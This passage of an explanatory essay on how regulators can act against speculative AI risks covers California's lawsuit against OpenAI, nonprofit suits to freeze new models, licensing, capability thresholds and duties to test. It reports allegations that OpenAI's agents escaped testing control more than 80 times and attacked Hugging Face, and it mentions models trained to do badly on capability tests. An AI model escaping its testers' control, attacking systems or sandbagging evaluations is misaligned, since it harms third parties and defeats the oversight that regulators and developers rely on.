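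Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so the department did not have to show that the models exposed anybody to a risk of injury. Congress has also exempted most of the department's export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. Chevron could challenge the inspector's finding about its stairs before an independent tribunal and prove it wrong. Without an equivalent hearing, the public can't tell whether the June order prevented a disaster or needlessly interrupted Anthropic's business for 19 days.

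The following table compares what each regulator would have to show.

| Power | What the regulator has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 prosecution | A material risk, beyond reasonable doubt | Unlimited fine |
| Prohibition notice | A risk of serious personal injury, if the developer appeals | The activity stops |
| SB 53 | A breach of the duties to publish, follow or report | Up to $1 million per violation |
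| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A serious and substantiated concern, for mitigation measures | Mitigation, with large fines for refusing |
| US export controls | No risk of injury | Withdrawal |

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in *People v OpenAI* under two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove the nuisance.

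California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. This cleverly avoids the dispute between experts, because Bonta needs to prove only that a company ran a hazardous experiment carelessly, which doesn't require a theory of why AI systems might turn on people.

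According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the allegations are true, the gap is strong evidence that OpenAI misled the public. The count of 80 is weaker evidence of danger, since some of the incidents may have been trivial. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI gave investigators little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

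Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework. A court could decide whether OpenAI kept that promise without judging how likely a catastrophe is.

OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Smalley (2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*) quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI also says it notified the affected organisations. The improvements are relevant to whether a judge needs to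 order anything more. The point about other laboratories could hurt OpenAI, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee.

The case is at the pleading stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta was still introducing the lawsuit to the public in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

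He wants OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, the penalty would be $88 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests models could easily matter more than either penalty.

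### Is this pre-harm enforcement?

Bonta's case only partly shows that regulators can act on a speculative risk. Nobody died or was injured, so he is acting before the kind of catastrophe that people fear. But the case follows an attack on Hugging Face, which said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. A lawyer defending a developer with no such incident could fairly say that the case is no precedent for suing over a danger that has never materialised.

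The nuisance claim is more concerned with future harm, because Bonta wants the court to order the removal of a continuing danger. *People v ConAgra* (2017) is a useful Californian precedent. An appeal court upheld an order making former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove the hazard from older homes. The order was meant to protect children who had not yet swallowed any lead. But everyone accepted that lead poisons children, and the state had to prove that the companies knew this when they promoted the paint for use in homes.

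Four nonprofits brought a more ambitious case on 12 November, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) also lists past hacking incidents, but the order they seek depends mainly on the risk of future catastrophe. Much of their evidence for that risk comes from the defendants' own executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

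The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue, because since 2004 private parties have had to show that they lost money or property to use the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits are in a better position than Walter Wagner was in the collider case. They would still have to persuade a judge that stopping five companies' research is a proportionate response.

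According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report, Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November. The judge could grant the motion without finding that every new model is dangerous, but would need a reason to think that OpenAI can't be trusted to supervise itself.

### Make developers plan and publish

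Procedural duties like those in SB 53 are the easiest way around the problem of proof. An expert who thinks catastrophe is impossible can still agree that a company failed to publish a required document. These duties also produce evidence. If a framework prohibits releasing a model with a certain ability, and a test later finds that ability, the developer's decision to release the model anyway would be strong evidence in a prosecution.

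The drawback is that a developer can follow the rules perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Parliament could reduce this problem by setting minimum standards for the framework, including how often an outsider must test the safeguards. It would then have to choose standards that won't be obsolete in a year. It could also require developers to report near misses, which would be more useful than California's rule and wouldn't cost much. Developers should have to report an incident in which hundreds of agents break into another company, even if the only damage is to that company's servers.

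### Set the threshold in advance

Parliament could instead decide that certain duties apply once a model passes a capability threshold, such as beating most expert virologists on a specified test. The regulator would have to prove the model's score, but the developer couldn't avoid the duties by arguing that no terrorist would ever use the model, because Parliament would have settled that question when it chose the threshold.

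Scores can be misleading, though, because a developer might train its model to do badly on the chosen test, or the model might do well while being little help in a laboratory. California and the EU avoid part of this difficulty by counting the computing power used in training. California also counts the computing power used for later modifications, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting training into stages.

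Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but any change still requires the legislature to act.

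### Make the developer prove safety

Licensing goes furthest, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody in Britain may run a nuclear reactor without a licence, and an operator must make a case that the reactor is safe before the regulator lets it start. Under a similar system for AI, a developer could not run its agents until it could explain how it would contain them.

Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. A regulator that demanded proof would have to refuse every advanced model, but accepting weaker evidence might give the public false confidence.

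Suppose a licensing test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly rejects 20% of safe ones. If 5 out of 100 new models are dangerous, the test would reject 4.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones on average, so about four in five rejections would be mistakes. For every 200 models tested, one dangerous model would still get a licence. The test might be worth using if a dangerous model could kill 100,000 people, but not if the worst it could do was write slightly better phishing emails.

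Licensing also favours large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, and a British licence can't stop somebody from publishing a model's weights abroad. The June episode shows that if officials control access to the market without published standards or an appeal, a licence may depend on a company's relations with the government as much as on its model.

### Make developers look for the danger

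A duty to investigate requires a developer to find out whether a suspected danger exists. Britain already has a general version in the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which require employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks their work creates, including risks to people they do not employ. A company that trains models in Britain is an employer, so if its assessment was inadequate, an inspector could serve an improvement notice ordering it to correct the breach. Unlike a prohibition notice, an improvement notice is suspended during an appeal.

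The courts have also made it harder for employers to escape liability by not looking for risks. In the civil case *Allison v London Underground* (2008), a Tube driver had strained her hand using her train's control handle. The Court of Appeal held that what an employer should have known depends on what a proper risk assessment would have revealed. A developer that skipped the obvious tests would therefore have trouble defending itself by saying it didn't know about the risk.

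Section 14 of the 1974 Act also allows HSE to investigate any situation where it thinks this necessary or expedient for the Act's purposes. Its inspectors can enter workplaces, demand documents and question staff. HSE would probably have to borrow specialists from the AI Security Institute to understand much of what it found. These powers would also be of little use if a model's developer and documents were all in San Francisco.

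Investigation can be worthwhile even when an immediate safeguard isn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model adds 100 deaths a year on average, and a 90% chance that it adds none. A safeguard that removes the danger costs £50 million a year. It would save an expected 10 lives a year, worth £10 million at HSE's 2001 valuation, so buying it now would cost five times its expected benefit.

Now suppose a £2 million test can show which case is true. There is a 10% chance that it finds the danger, and the developer would then spend £50 million to save 100 lives worth £100 million, a net gain of £50 million. The average gain in the first year is 10% of that, or £5 million, which is more than the test costs.

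Real tests are much less conclusive than this one, which reduces their value. A thorough investigation can also produce evidence for a later prosecution, so a company's lawyers may want its staff to ask narrow questions and write very little down. Lawmakers could counter this by punishing companies more severely for failing to test than for honestly reporting a bad result. They would also have to keep the most dangerous results secret.

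### Should a speculative risk make anyone liable?

There is a good case against punishing companies for failing to guard against speculative risks. People can imagine an unlimited number of disasters, and a company can't know in advance which of them a regulator will take seriously. Precautions can also harm people. If a delayed model would have helped researchers find a cancer drug a year sooner, some patients will die who might have lived, but nobody will be able to name them in court. And if a danger turns out not to exist, the state will have punished a company for failing to prevent something that was never going to happen.

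California's committee quoted the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that early precautions based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared or even make the danger impossible to reduce.

The usual alternative is to let companies take the risk and make them pay for any harm. This works reasonably well for car accidents, but not for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company responsible could pay. At £1 million per death, compensation for 100,000 deaths would come to £100 billion, excluding injuries. The nonprofits' complaint cites a November 2026 filing for investors in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This suggests that the victims of one might never receive full compensation. It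 isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because such filings list many things that will probably never happen.

The objection that a risk is speculative is much stronger against punishing a company for the risk itself than against punishing it for refusing to test a model or lying about the results. A mechanic who certifies a car's brakes without inspecting them deserves a penalty even if the brakes work perfectly. The size of the penalty should reflect the missed inspection rather than the worst imaginable crash.

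But a fine for failing to test can't keep a dangerous model off the market. If a developer ran every required test, published alarming results and released the model anyway, a regulator with only procedural powers couldn't stop the release. It would need something like the Commission's power under Article 93, with an independent tribunal to hear the appeal quickly.
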